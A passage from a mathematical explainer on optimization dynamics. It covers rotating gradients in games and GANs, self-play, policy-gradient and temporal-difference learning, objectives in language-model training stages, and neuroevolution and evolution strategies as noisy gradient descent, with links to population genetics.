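Most games mix the two. Balduzzi and colleagues tested one with the losses

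$$\ell_1 = \tfrac12x^2+10xy, \qquad \ell_2 = \tfrac12y^2-10xy.$$

In continuous time, the pair spirals in to the origin despite the rotation. With finite steps, each update multiplies the squared distance from the origin by $(1-\eta)^2+100\eta^2$. That factor is 0.99 for a learning rate of 0.01, 1.04 for 0.032 and 1.81 for 0.1. In the experiment, these rates gave very slow convergence, slow divergence and fast divergence, respectively. Training converges only for rates below about 0.02, whereas any rate below 2 would work without the $xy$ terms.

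Balduzzi and colleagues add $A^{\mathsf T}\xi$ to $\xi$. In the $xy$ game this extra term is $(x,y)$, and stepping against it leads straight to the origin. The adjustment may sometimes make a player raise its own loss. They accept this because they want a stable end point and do not care about the losses themselves.

Opposed interests do not always cause rotation. If the player who controls $x$ has loss $x^2+y^2$ and the player who controls $y$ has loss $-(x^2+y^2)$, the game is zero-sum, but neither player's gradient depends on the other's variable. Together they descend the potential $x^2-y^2$, so $x$ goes to zero and $y$ goes to infinity.

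A similar split exists for selection. Earlier work showed that every finite game is the sum of a potential game, in which the players' incentives align, and a harmonic game, in which they oppose each other. The replicator equation converges in potential games. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024) proved in *A geometric decomposition of finite games* that in harmonic games it returns close to almost every starting point infinitely often. Ordinary distance doesn't suit the replicator equation, so they had to use the Shahshahani metric, under which selection with constant fitness is steepest ascent.

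### Adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. A toy version shows the circling. Let every "real image" be the number 0, let the generator always produce $\theta$, and let the discriminator give an image $x$ the score $\psi x$. Training raises the discriminator's score for fakes relative to real images, while the generator's updates lower it. With the usual logistic loss,

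$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -g\,\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = g\,\theta, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{\theta\psi}}.$$

Since $g$ is positive, this is the $xy$ game at a varying speed, and $\theta^2+\psi^2$ stays constant.

A common cure penalizes the discriminator when its score changes steeply from one image to the next. In the toy version the slope is $\psi$. A penalty of $\tfrac12\gamma\psi^2$ adds $-\gamma\psi$ to the discriminator's motion, and then

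$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12(\theta^2+\psi^2) = -\gamma\psi^2 \le 0.$$

The penalty acts like friction on the ball in the valley, and by the same argument the pair converges to the origin.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) tests such penalties on small networks with StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. The paper uses the classic loss and a "relativistic" loss, which scores each fake against a real image.

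| Loss | Slope penalty | Kinds of image produced | Divergence from the true mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Real images only | Training diverged | – |
| Relativistic | Real images only | Training diverged | – |
| Classic | Real and fake images | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | Real and fake images | 1,000 | 0.078 |

Penalizing the discriminator's slope on both real and fake images stabilized the training, and the relativistic loss then recovered the missing kinds of image. Huang and colleagues had proved that the relativistic loss converges with a penalty on real images alone, but only from starts near the equilibrium. New networks start far from the equilibrium and, with that penalty alone, outside its basin of attraction. There the penalty did little to control the discriminator's behaviour on fake images.

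Balduzzi and colleagues saw behavior closer to the circling in a smaller test, where the data formed a grid of 16 clusters. Under ordinary gradient descent, the generator covered only some clusters at a time and later moved between them. With the extra term, it settled on all 16.

### Self-play

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing copies of itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes this as posing and mastering a sequence of objectives, with no objective specified in advance. The obvious measure of progress, the win rate against the current opponent, cannot serve as a Lyapunov function, because in a symmetric game a program wins half its games against its own copy however good it gets. Wins over successive opponents show overall improvement only if winning is transitive, and it was not for the yeast that lost to its ancestor. *A Comparison of Self-Play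 Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) reports that when plain self-play was used on a version of rock-paper-scissors, almost all the saved versions of the program alternated between beating and losing to one another.

One common remedy is to keep training against old opponents. OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its games against its latest parameters and 20% against past versions. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the games against past versions were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which a program can no longer beat anything except its immediate predecessor.

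Averaging also helps, since the average of a loop lies inside it. In the $xy$ game with alternating updates, Gidel and colleagues proved that the average position converges to the origin even though the pair itself never does. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained by plain self-play on a strategy game with hidden information. A running average of the program's parameters consistently played better than the latest parameters. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Averaging also smooths out random noise, so the improvement from averaging doesn't show that the unaveraged program was cycling.

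A more direct remedy changes the reward. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, charge each player for moving away from a reference strategy. Let $D$ be the relative entropy of the altered game's equilibrium to the players' current strategies, added over both players. They proved that in two-player zero-sum games

$$\frac{dD}{dt} \le -\eta D,$$

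where $\eta$ is now the strength of the charge, so $D$ shrinks exponentially. Relative entropy was also the Lyapunov function near an evolutionarily stable strategy, but here the designers create the attractor. The charge shifts the equilibrium, so they solve a series of altered games, each with the last solution as its reference, and the solutions converge to the equilibrium of the original game. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) credits a related idea for its program's success at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces: it matches the strength of this kind of regularization to the size of the updates.

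### Reinforcement learning in a fixed environment

Reinforcement learning can look like another case without a fixed loss, because the program generates its own training data and those data change as it learns. But if the environment is fixed, so is the objective. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a program with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $y$, and $R(y)$ the reward for it. The expected reward is

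$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y).$$

Training changes which answers are common, but the expected reward $J$ already accounts for this and depends only on the parameters, not on time. Its exact gradient is the average of $R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over the program's own answers. Under gradient flow, $-J$ is therefore a Lyapunov function, as the loss was in ordinary training.

Common update rules depart from this gradient. In tasks with several steps, programmers often discount later rewards, so that a reward $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value. The true gradient then credits each action with the discounted rewards that follow it, and multiplies the contribution of an action at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined eight algorithms in a popular software library. All eight omitted the factor $\gamma^t$, and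 only one of the eight papers describing them mentioned this.

They proved with a small example that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. A program first decides whether to continue, which it does with probability $p_1$, and then whether to take an action that earns 1, which it does with probability $p_2$. Each probability depends on its own parameter through the logistic curve, so $dp_i/d\theta_i = p_i(1-p_i)$. The expected updates are

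$$F_1 = \gamma\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2, \qquad F_2 = p_1\,p_2(1-p_2).$$

If $F_1$ and $F_2$ were the partial derivatives of one function, the derivative of $F_1$ with respect to $\theta_2$ would equal the derivative of $F_2$ with respect to $\theta_1$. They differ by a factor of $\gamma$, so no such function exists for any $\gamma$ below 1. The antisymmetric part of Balduzzi and colleagues' matrix is nonzero, even though there is only one learner.

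Yet this example has a Lyapunov function, the chance of success $p_1p_2$, which is the one people would name. $F_1$ is never negative and $F_2$ is always positive, so $p_1p_2$ keeps rising, which shows that an update can improve an objective without following its gradient.

In Nota and Thomas's other, more worrying example, a program has one parameter, which sets its probability $p$ of choosing action A at every step. At the first step, A earns 1 and the alternative earns −1. At the second, A earns −2 and the alternative earns 2, but A leads to a final reward of 100 and the alternative to one of −100. Always choosing A is best whether one counts all the rewards or only the first. With $\gamma=0$ and the outer factor missing, the expected update is $2p(1-p)-4p(1-p) = -2p(1-p)$, so $p$ falls to zero and the program approaches the worst possible total, −99. The update is a gradient, as any smooth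 update of a single parameter is, but it climbs $-2p$ instead of the reward.

These examples concern only the omission of the outer factor. Nota and Thomas caution that real algorithms have other modifications that the theorem doesn't directly cover, and that methods without the outer factor have worked well in practice, though nobody has fully explained why.

Temporal-difference learning, which estimates how much reward will follow each state, also isn't gradient descent in general. It moves each estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The update treats that target as fixed, although the target is itself an estimate that will move. Suppose three states follow one another in a cycle with no rewards, so the correct estimates are all zero. The estimates $a$, $b$ and $c$ then obey

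$$\frac{da}{dt} = \gamma b-a, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \gamma c-b, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = \gamma a-c.$$

The first equation depends on $b$ but the second doesn't depend on $a$, so they are not the partial derivatives of a single function. The estimates spiral in, and the sum of their squares always falls when $\gamma$ is below 1. Nota and Thomas cite a more general guarantee that the method converges if the estimates are linear in the parameters and the data come from the policy being evaluated. The method can diverge with nonlinear estimates, such as those of a neural network.

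### Which stages of language-model training have a fixed objective

Developers train a language model in several stages, and only some have an objective that stays put.

| Stage | The objective depends on | Is it fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A collection of text | Yes, unless engineers change the mix |
| Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker | A set of questions and the checker | Yes, within a stage |
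| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | The reward model's scores | Only until someone retrains it |
| Self-play or multi-agent training | Other players that are also learning | No |

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text. The text doesn't depend on the model, so the average prediction loss is a fixed function of the parameters, and the results for stochastic gradient descent apply.

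With an automatic checker, the reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) states the aim as maximizing expected reward by gradient ascent and treats the whole answer as a single action. With only one action, there are no later rewards to discount, so Nota and Thomas's problem doesn't arise. But the function that training increases may not be the expected reward. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several algorithms perform stochastic gradient ascent on an increasing function of $t$, the probability of a correct answer, averaged over questions. For REINFORCE, the oldest of these algorithms, that function is $t$ itself.

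For GRPO, a popular newer method, it is close to $\arcsin\sqrt t$. GRPO draws several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. For rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{t(1-t)}$, so the update for one question is roughly

$$\frac{\nabla t}{\sqrt{t(1-t)}} = 2\,\nabla\arcsin\sqrt t.$$

A given change in $t$ therefore counts about five times as much for a question the model gets right 1% of the time as for one it gets right half the time. Both objectives are highest when every answer is correct, but if a model cannot get everything right, training on them may lead to different trade-offs between questions.

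The standard version, set out in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model. This penalty leaves the objective fixed as long as the reference model stays the same. The standard version also limits how much credit an update gets for moving away from the parameters that produced the current batch of answers, so the formula being differentiated changes from batch to batch.

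*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes a simpler arrangement. The model writes 8 or 16 answers to each question in a batch of 128, a rule-based check compares them with known answers, and the model is updated only once per batch, so the limit never takes effect. The recipe also divides by the total length of the sampled answers. This makes each answer's weight depend on which other answers are sampled with it, so the expected update need not be exactly the gradient of any function. Training uses only mathematics questions first, then only programming questions. Each stage has its own fixed objective, and the second objective does not prevent the score on the first from falling.

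Many desirable qualities can't be checked automatically, so developers can train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. The objective is fixed as long as the reward model's parameters are frozen. If developers retrain it on the language model's latest answers, each round changes the function that the language model is trained to maximize, and the state has to include both networks. The pair then resembles a GAN, except that people's judgements supply an outside standard. If those judgements are stable and the reward model comes to match them, the objective stops changing. If the reward model keeps correcting one error while reintroducing another, the two networks could cycle without settling.

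Self-play for language models is newer. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model plays two-player zero-sum language games against itself, and *GameSmith* (2026) extends the approach to synthesised games. *SPIRAL* reports that training against a fixed opponent failed, while self-play kept improving and produced reasoning skills that carried over beyond the games. The moving objective helped because the opponent stayed challenging. But the games did not reward reasoning itself, so even a proof that play converges to an equilibrium would not guarantee that reasoning improves.

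## Neuroevolution as noisy gradient descent

Neuroevolution trains a neural network without calculating gradients. It changes the parameters at random and keeps the changes that help, so it looks more like natural selection than gradient descent. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) proved that if the mutations are small enough, the simplest form of neuroevolution is nearly the same as gradient descent on the loss with added noise.

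### The Metropolis rule

The procedure uses one network and no population. It repeats three steps:

1. Add an independent random number to every parameter. The numbers come from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mutation size. Call the whole list of changes $\epsilon$.
2. Calculate the change in loss, $\Delta L = L(\theta+\epsilon)-L(\theta)$.
3. Keep the mutation with probability $\min(1, e^{-\beta\Delta L})$. Otherwise restore the old parameters.

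Step 3 is the Metropolis rule, which physicists introduced in the 1950s to simulate molecules. It keeps every mutation that doesn't raise the loss and some that do. The temperature is $T = 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, the rule keeps a mutation that raises the loss by 0.1 37% of the time. At zero temperature, where $\beta$ is infinite, it keeps no mutation that raises the loss.

### The average movement and the noise

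For small mutations, $\Delta L \approx \epsilon\cdot\nabla L$. Compare a mutation with its exact opposite, which is equally likely. One of the two goes downhill, and the rule always keeps it. The other goes uphill by the same amount, and at finite temperature the rule keeps it with probability of about $1-\beta\,|\epsilon\cdot\nabla L|$. The two nearly cancel, but a little downhill movement is left over. Averaged over all mutations, the movement per step is

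$$\langle\Delta\theta\rangle = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big\langle \epsilon\,(\epsilon\cdot\nabla L)\big\rangle = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

This is a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\beta\sigma^2/2$. Since nearly all small mutations survive, each parameter also gets a random push of typical size $\sigma$ at every step.

In a single step, the noise is far larger than the average movement. On a constant slope of 1, with $\beta = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, a parameter moves downhill by 0.0005 per step on average, with a random push of about 0.01. The downhill movement adds up while the pushes partly cancel, so both reach about 0.2 after 400 steps. After 10,000 steps, the parameter has moved down by 5, give or take 1. Smaller mutations don't reduce the noise over a given distance. If $\sigma$ is half as large, the movement and the noise both take four times as many steps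 to reach 0.2. Only a lower temperature makes the path closer to gradient descent's.

At zero temperature the calculation changes, because the rule rejects every uphill mutation. Whether a small mutation survives depends only on its component along the gradient. Counting rejected attempts as no movement, that component averages $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$, in the downhill direction:

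$$\langle\Delta\theta\rangle = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}.$$

The noise has variance $\sigma^2/2$ in each parameter, half as much as before, because half of the attempts change nothing. The process moves in the direction of gradient descent, but its speed no longer depends on the slope, so unlike plain gradient descent, it doesn't slow down as the ground flattens. Engineers call this normalized gradient descent. The formula fails close to a stationary point, where the slope changes noticeably within the length of one mutation.

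### Tests on small networks

Whitelam and colleagues trained three networks to reproduce one period of a sine curve and compared the average of many mutation runs with a single run of gradient descent. At zero temperature, they used normalized gradient descent for the comparison.

| Network | Parameters | Temperature | Runs averaged | Match with gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 30 neurons | 90 | Zero | 1,000 | Close, except for some of the largest weights |
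| Eight hidden layers of 32 neurons | 7,489 | Zero | 100 | Essentially identical |
| One hidden layer of 256 neurons | 768 | $\beta = 1{,}000$ | 1,000 | Approximate |

The mutations were tiny. In the first network $\sigma$ was about 0.0000025, while the initial parameters were typically about 0.01. Ten mutations corresponded to one step of gradient descent, so each run needed ten million mutations to match a million steps. With larger mutations, the averages drifted away from gradient descent. In the deep network, they no longer matched gradient descent when Whitelam and colleagues made the mutations a thousand times larger. The smallest network could still learn with mutations too large to match gradient descent, but it followed a different path.

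At finite temperature, single runs bore little resemblance to gradient descent, and only the average followed it. The average loss also differed from that of gradient descent during the first rapid fall. Mutations a tenth as large reduced this gap. (Whitelam and colleagues count each of these smaller mutations as a tenth of a gradient step, but their own learning rate, $\beta\sigma^2/2$, makes it a hundredth.)

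The average of the mutation runs can also differ from gradient descent, whatever the mutation size. The average position moves according to the average of the gradients at the runs' positions. This equals the gradient at the average position if the loss is quadratic, and nearly equals it if the runs stay close together. On the square-root function $(x^2-2)^2$, gradient descent from 0.1 goes to $+\sqrt2$. At a high enough temperature, some mutation runs go to $-\sqrt2$ instead, and the average ends up between the two roots, where there may be no runs.

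### The quantity that falls

At zero temperature the loss never rises in any run, whatever the size of the mutations, whereas gradient descent with finite steps can raise it. Mutations also move a network off some stationary points where gradient flow would stay. For example, if the estimate of the square root starts at exactly zero, which is a local maximum of the loss, any small mutation lowers the loss, so the rule keeps the mutation.

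The network can get stuck in a local minimum, because it can leave only if a single mutation lands somewhere with a lower loss. If there is one parameter and the nearest such point is 100 mutation sizes away, the chance is below $e^{-5000}$ per attempt. In practice, the target set is therefore much the same as for gradient flow, and the network returns to it if someone overwrites its parameters. The same exceptions also apply, such as logistic loss on separable data, which keeps falling while the weights grow without limit.

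At finite temperature the loss can rise, even on average. Whitelam and colleagues give the average loss a rate of change of $-\tfrac12\beta\sigma^2\|\nabla L\|^2$, which is never positive. But random pushes also raise the loss wherever it curves upwards, and this effect is of the same order in $\sigma$. The full rate is

$$\frac{d\langle L\rangle}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\big\langle\|\nabla L\|^2\big\rangle + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\big\langle\operatorname{Tr}H\big\rangle,$$

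where $\operatorname{Tr}H$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. On a bowl with $k$ curved directions, the two terms balance at an average loss of $k/(2\beta)$, however steep the bowl is. A run that starts at the bottom therefore gets worse on average. To keep the average loss down to 0.01 with a million curved directions, $\beta$ would have to be 50 million.

The quantity that falls is a free energy of the distribution $\rho$ of parameters over many runs,

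$$F(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_\rho[L] - T\,H(\rho),$$

where $H(\rho)$ is the entropy. The Metropolis rule makes moves between any two states balance when the probability of each state is proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$, so this is a steady state. $F$ falls for the same reason as Chaudhari and Soatto's free energy for stochastic gradient descent, but here the mutations are equally strong in every direction, so the potential is the loss itself.

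The steady state is well defined only if the integral of $e^{-\beta L}$ over all parameters is finite. Whitelam and colleagues treat it as well defined, but in their shallow networks the integral is infinite. The hidden neurons saturate, so making their incoming weights very large hardly changes the output, and the loss stays bounded over an infinite volume of parameter space. The free energy can then keep falling without the distribution settling. Penalizing large weights or restricting them to a bounded range restores the steady state.

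### Whether the result applies to organisms

The proof assumes that the loss is a fixed function of the parameters. The rule compares each mutant with its parent on the same scale, so at zero temperature a series of improvements can never return to its starting point. Organisms can replace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and then no fixed loss falls at every replacement. A moving optimum also breaks the assumption. The result therefore extends the guarantee for gradient flow to one kind of mutation and selection, and the guarantee applies to organisms only if their fitness behaves like a fixed loss.

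Whitelam and colleagues also limit their claim to a single network that mutates and passes or fails the test. Methods in which networks compete or mutations alter a network's wiring don't correspond to simple gradient descent.

Grimmer accepts the mathematics but calls the result "scientifically inert" for evolutionary biologists, because the procedure takes its acceptance rule and temperature from statistical physics rather than population genetics. Chance affects real populations because a finite number of individuals reproduce, and he thinks no biologist should model this as heat, even if the equations were the same.

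If the loss is $-\log f$ and $\beta$ is $N-1$, the Metropolis rule favours jumps to fitter types over the reverse jumps by the same factor as Moran's model does for a population of $N$ with rare mutations. The long-run probabilities therefore agree, and a higher temperature corresponds to a smaller population. The rates still differ, because the Metropolis rule keeps every beneficial mutation, whereas chance eliminates most of them in Moran's model. The match also requires constant fitness and no sexual reproduction. Grimmer is therefore right that the procedure doesn't simulate evolution, but its steady state can match one from population genetics.

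For engineers, he considers the result clean and useful, because it explains why neuroevolution often performs about as well as methods that calculate gradients. It also shows that trial and error can follow a gradient that nobody has computed. (Grimmer's own derivation starts from population genetics instead.)

### The number of mutations needed

Following the gradient in this way can be expensive. A mutation of size $\sigma$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\sigma^2\operatorname{Tr}H$ through curvature alone, so it survives only if its movement along the gradient makes up for this. If many directions contribute to the curvature, the best mutation size is about $1.2\,\|\nabla L\|/\operatorname{Tr}H$, and the loss then falls by about $0.2\,\|\nabla L\|^2/\operatorname{Tr}H$ per attempt. By the descent lemma, one gradient step with learning rate $1/S$ lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla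 L\|^2/(2S)$, where $S$ is the sharpness. One gradient step therefore does the work of at least

$$2.5\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}H}{S}$$

mutations. On a bowl equally curved in all of $d$ directions, that is $2.5d$, or 2.5 million mutations for a million parameters. If the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, the number can be far smaller. The cost depends on how many directions matter to the loss, and a network can have many parameters but few such directions.

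Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2022) support this with experiments in a follow-up paper, *Training neural networks using Metropolis Monte Carlo and an adaptive variant*. They again trained networks on a sine curve at zero temperature. As they widened a network from about a hundred parameters to about a million, the share of mutations that survived at a given loss fell only about tenfold. That share fell much more sharply as the loss got smaller.

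They also trained a network with 13,002 parameters to recognize handwritten digits. Mutation reached about 95% accuracy, compared with 96% for gradient descent, which learned faster at first. With a network of 11 million parameters, both methods reached about 99.2%, but gradient descent was considerably faster. Each mutation takes somewhat less computation than a gradient step, since it only requires running the network forwards, but the saving is too small to make up for the difference in speed.

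Uneven networks, in which some neurons have many more inputs than others, caused more trouble than large ones. A single mutation size can overwhelm one part of an uneven network and barely affect another, so Whitelam and colleagues adapted the mutation size to each weight.

Mutation can also succeed where gradient descent fails. The researchers trained a simple recurrent network to tell handwritten zeros from ones by reading each image's 784 pixels one at a time. Gradient descent failed at every learning rate they tried, because the gradient was almost zero in some regions and enormous in others. Mutation with a shrinking step size reached 99.8% accuracy. This doesn't contradict the 2021 proof, because at zero temperature the average movement depends on the gradient's direction but not its length.

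### Evolution strategies for large language models

Evolution strategies, a related family of methods, drop the test of acceptance. The computer makes $n$ randomly altered copies of a model, measures the reward $R$ that each one earns, and moves the original towards the alterations that did well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i,$$

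where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and the entries of each $\epsilon_i$ now have standard deviation 1. On average, the update is exactly gradient ascent on

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\right],$$

the expected reward of a randomly altered copy. With a fixed reward function, small steps and enough copies, $-J$ is therefore the quantity that falls, instead of $-R$. $J$ is smooth even when $R$ is not. If a model with one parameter earns 1 when the parameter is positive and 0 otherwise, the slope of $R$ is zero everywhere except at the jump, but $J$ rises steadily through it.

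Two errors make the update differ from the gradient of $R$. The first comes from smoothing and remains even with infinitely many copies. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, proved that this error vanishes as the number of parameters $d$ grows if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$, and that this condition cannot in general be relaxed. The length of an alteration is about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so with seven billion parameters, keeping it below 0.1 requires a $\sigma$ of about a millionth.

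The second error comes from using few copies. Where the reward is roughly linear, the error in the estimated gradient is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ times as long as the true gradient, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of copies. With seven billion parameters and 30 copies, the error is about 15,000 times as long, so each update is almost at right angles to the true gradient.

Yet *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used only 30 copies to tune all the parameters of seven language models, which ranged from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The task was to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression with a required value. The method beat two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and the older PPO, on every model. It raised one model with 3 billion parameters from 10% correct to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%.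 The margin was much smaller on some other models, and these are the developers' own results on one task. A likely explanation for why 30 copies were enough is that the reward is insensitive to most random changes in a model that has already learned language, so most of the error does no harm.

Training from scratch appears to need many more copies. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model this way with up to 1,048,576 copies per update. It slightly outperformed a model trained by stochastic gradient descent on batches of the same size, but the two models had different designs, and the largest run took about 180 times as many hours of computing. A model trained with only two copies per update did much worse. Their method was more competitive for tuning, raising a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a 2025 mathematics contest from 7% to 33% after 12 hours on 32 processors.

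More recent work uses evolution strategies when gradients are hard to obtain or when finding a single best answer is not the only goal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) rewards a model for agreement between its answer to a question and its separate report of whether it knows the answer. The two responses come from independent inputs, so ordinary backpropagation gives no gradient linking them. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares how many mathematics problems models can solve within several attempts after tuning by evolution strategies or by reinforcement learning.

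## Deriving gradient descent from population genetics

The Metropolis rule that links neuroevolution to gradient descent comes from physics, but several researchers have tried to derive gradient descent from assumptions closer to biology. Their results describe one step or one generation of selection. Whether successive steps climb the same function depends on the researchers' assumptions about fitness.

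### A parent, a clone and a mutant

Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI safety, gave the simplest derivation. He treats an organism's genome as a list of numbers, $x$, and scores its fitness with a fixed function, $f(x)$. The parent splits into a perfect clone and a mutant, $x+\epsilon$, and one of them becomes the next parent. The mutant wins with probability $P(\Delta f)$, which rises with its fitness advantage over the clone. If the clone wins, the contest starts again, so a step is complete only when a mutant wins.

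Sourbut assumes that mutations are very small and equally likely in every direction. A small mutation $\epsilon$ changes fitness by $\Delta f \approx \epsilon\cdot\nabla f$, so a mutant's chance of winning depends only on the mutation's length and its angle to the gradient. Each mutation to one side of the gradient has an equally likely mirror image on the other side with the same chance of winning, so sideways movements cancel on average. Uphill and downhill movements don't cancel, because an uphill mutant wins more often than its opposite. The expected step therefore points along the gradient of fitness.

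If $P$ is smooth, one can also work out the step's expected size. For tiny mutations with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction, it is

$$\langle\Delta x\rangle = \sigma^2\,\frac{P'(0)}{P(0)}\,\nabla f(x).$$

Sourbut suggests the logistic curve, $P = 1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta f})$, as one reasonable choice. It gives a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$, the same rate that the Metropolis rule gives.

### Dropping the assumptions

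No real population meets all of Sourbut's assumptions, as he says himself, and he considers what happens without each of them.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Fitness is a fixed function of the genome | Populations can settle into mixtures of types, cycle or diverge |
| The genome is a fixed number of continuous quantities | There is no exact gradient, only differences in fitness between neighbouring genomes |
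| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | The expected step is biased away from the gradient |
| Mutations are infinitesimal | Selection responds to differences over a finite distance, which only approximate the slope |
| There is one parent with two offspring | The proof still works if each mutation spreads or dies out before the next one arises |
| Organisms do not exchange genes | A version of the proof still works if genes eventually mix through the whole population |

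Uneven mutation changes how fast the population moves in each direction, but the expected step still goes uphill. If mutations have four times the variance in one direction as in another, the population moves four times as fast in that direction for the same slope.

Exchanging genes helps when many mutations are spreading at once, because they would otherwise be stuck in competing lineages. With exchange, each mutation spreads or disappears according to its own effect on fitness, and the typical genome moves by the sum of those that spread. Each of them points along the gradient on average, so their sum does too. Sourbut only sketches this version, which requires mutations too small to alter one another's effects and a population that never splits into species.

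The assumption of fixed fitness matters most. Sourbut compares selection when fitness changes to self-play and to population-based training, in which many networks train at once and copies of the better ones replace the worse ones. In his view, real selection is locally like stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and globally more like self-play among a population. His proof supports the local half, since it requires $f$ to stay fixed only while a mutant competes with a clone. It doesn't establish whether two successive steps climb the same function.

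### How much "equivalence" should claim

Sourbut described his result as a mathematical equivalence between selection and SGD. A commenter objected that SGD means more than gradient descent with noise added, because its noise comes from the random choice of training examples.

For example, suppose half of the examples push two parameters up by 1 each and the other half push both down by 1. The average gradient is zero, but every batch moves the two parameters together or not at all. In Sourbut's model, fitness is flat along both parameters, so a mutant in which one parameter rises and the other falls is as likely to win as one in which both rise. The two parameters therefore drift independently.

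Sourbut agreed that SGD can have such correlations, but replied that a less simplified model would have them too if the organisms met environments drawn at random from a distribution. For example, one environment might favour higher values of both traits, and another lower values of both.

The commenter also pointed out that the learning rate in Sourbut's model can depend on the gradient, unlike in plain gradient descent, and asked when it would be constant. The formula above implies that the rate is constant if $P$ is smooth and the mutations are so small that every contest is nearly even. If selection is so strong that the fitter competitor always wins, the expected step is about $0.8\sigma$ long however steep the slope is, much as in neuroevolution at zero temperature.

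In a population, $P$ is the probability that a new mutation spreads to everyone. If $f$ is the logarithm of fitness, the learning rate per successful mutation in Moran's model with $N$ individuals is $\sigma^2(N-1)/2$. This holds only for mutations whose advantage is far below $1/N$, because for stronger mutations the step is no longer proportional to the slope.

Sourbut considered the step size a minor detail, since many practical optimizers adjust it anyway. The commenter answered that these adjustments matter a lot in practice. Adam, a popular optimizer that gives each parameter its own step size, trains networks much faster than SGD and finds different solutions. If two methods were truly equivalent, nobody would need to check which differences matter for a given conclusion.

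The commenter's best point was that the derivation had to produce the gradient. If mutations are tiny and have no preferred direction, the gradient is the only direction in the model, so any rule that favours fitter mutants must follow it on average. By that standard, almost every method that compares nearby points is equivalent to gradient descent.

In a later review of his post, Sourbut acknowledged paying little attention to the step size and the distribution of the noise. He now places his models in the broad family of stochastic gradient methods and accepts that calling them "SGD" without qualification may mislead. The weaker claim is sound because, under his assumptions, selection takes noisy steps that point uphill on average.

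### The best of many mutants

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from a model of adaptation by the biologists John Gillespie and Allen Orr. In that model, a change in the environment leaves a well-adapted population slightly less fit than the best genomes within reach. Only a few mutations would improve its fitness, and the population moves to one of them with a probability proportional to its advantage. If three mutations offer gains of 1%, 2% and 3%, the population moves to the 3% mutation half the time.

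Kucharavy and colleagues assume that each organism has one copy of its genome, that selection is much stronger than chance, and that mutations are rare enough to spread or disappear one at a time. Their algorithm simplifies the biology by testing $N$ random changes to a neural network on one batch of data and keeping the best.

They prove that, as $N$ grows and the changes shrink, the chosen change approaches the step that SGD would take on the same batch. Over a short enough distance the loss is nearly linear, so the best change of a given length points straight downhill. With enough random changes, one will come arbitrarily close to that direction. Since both methods use the same batch, the limit includes SGD's batch noise, which Sourbut's model lacked. The step lengths match only because the proof caps the size of each change at the learning rate times the length of the gradient; with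 a fixed mutation size, only the directions would match.

The number of mutants needed grows very quickly with the number of parameters. With three parameters, about one random direction in 15 lies within 30 degrees of the gradient. With ten, it is one in 3,500, and with 100, roughly one in $10^{31}$. Kucharavy and colleagues accept that such close matches are unrealistic above 100 parameters.

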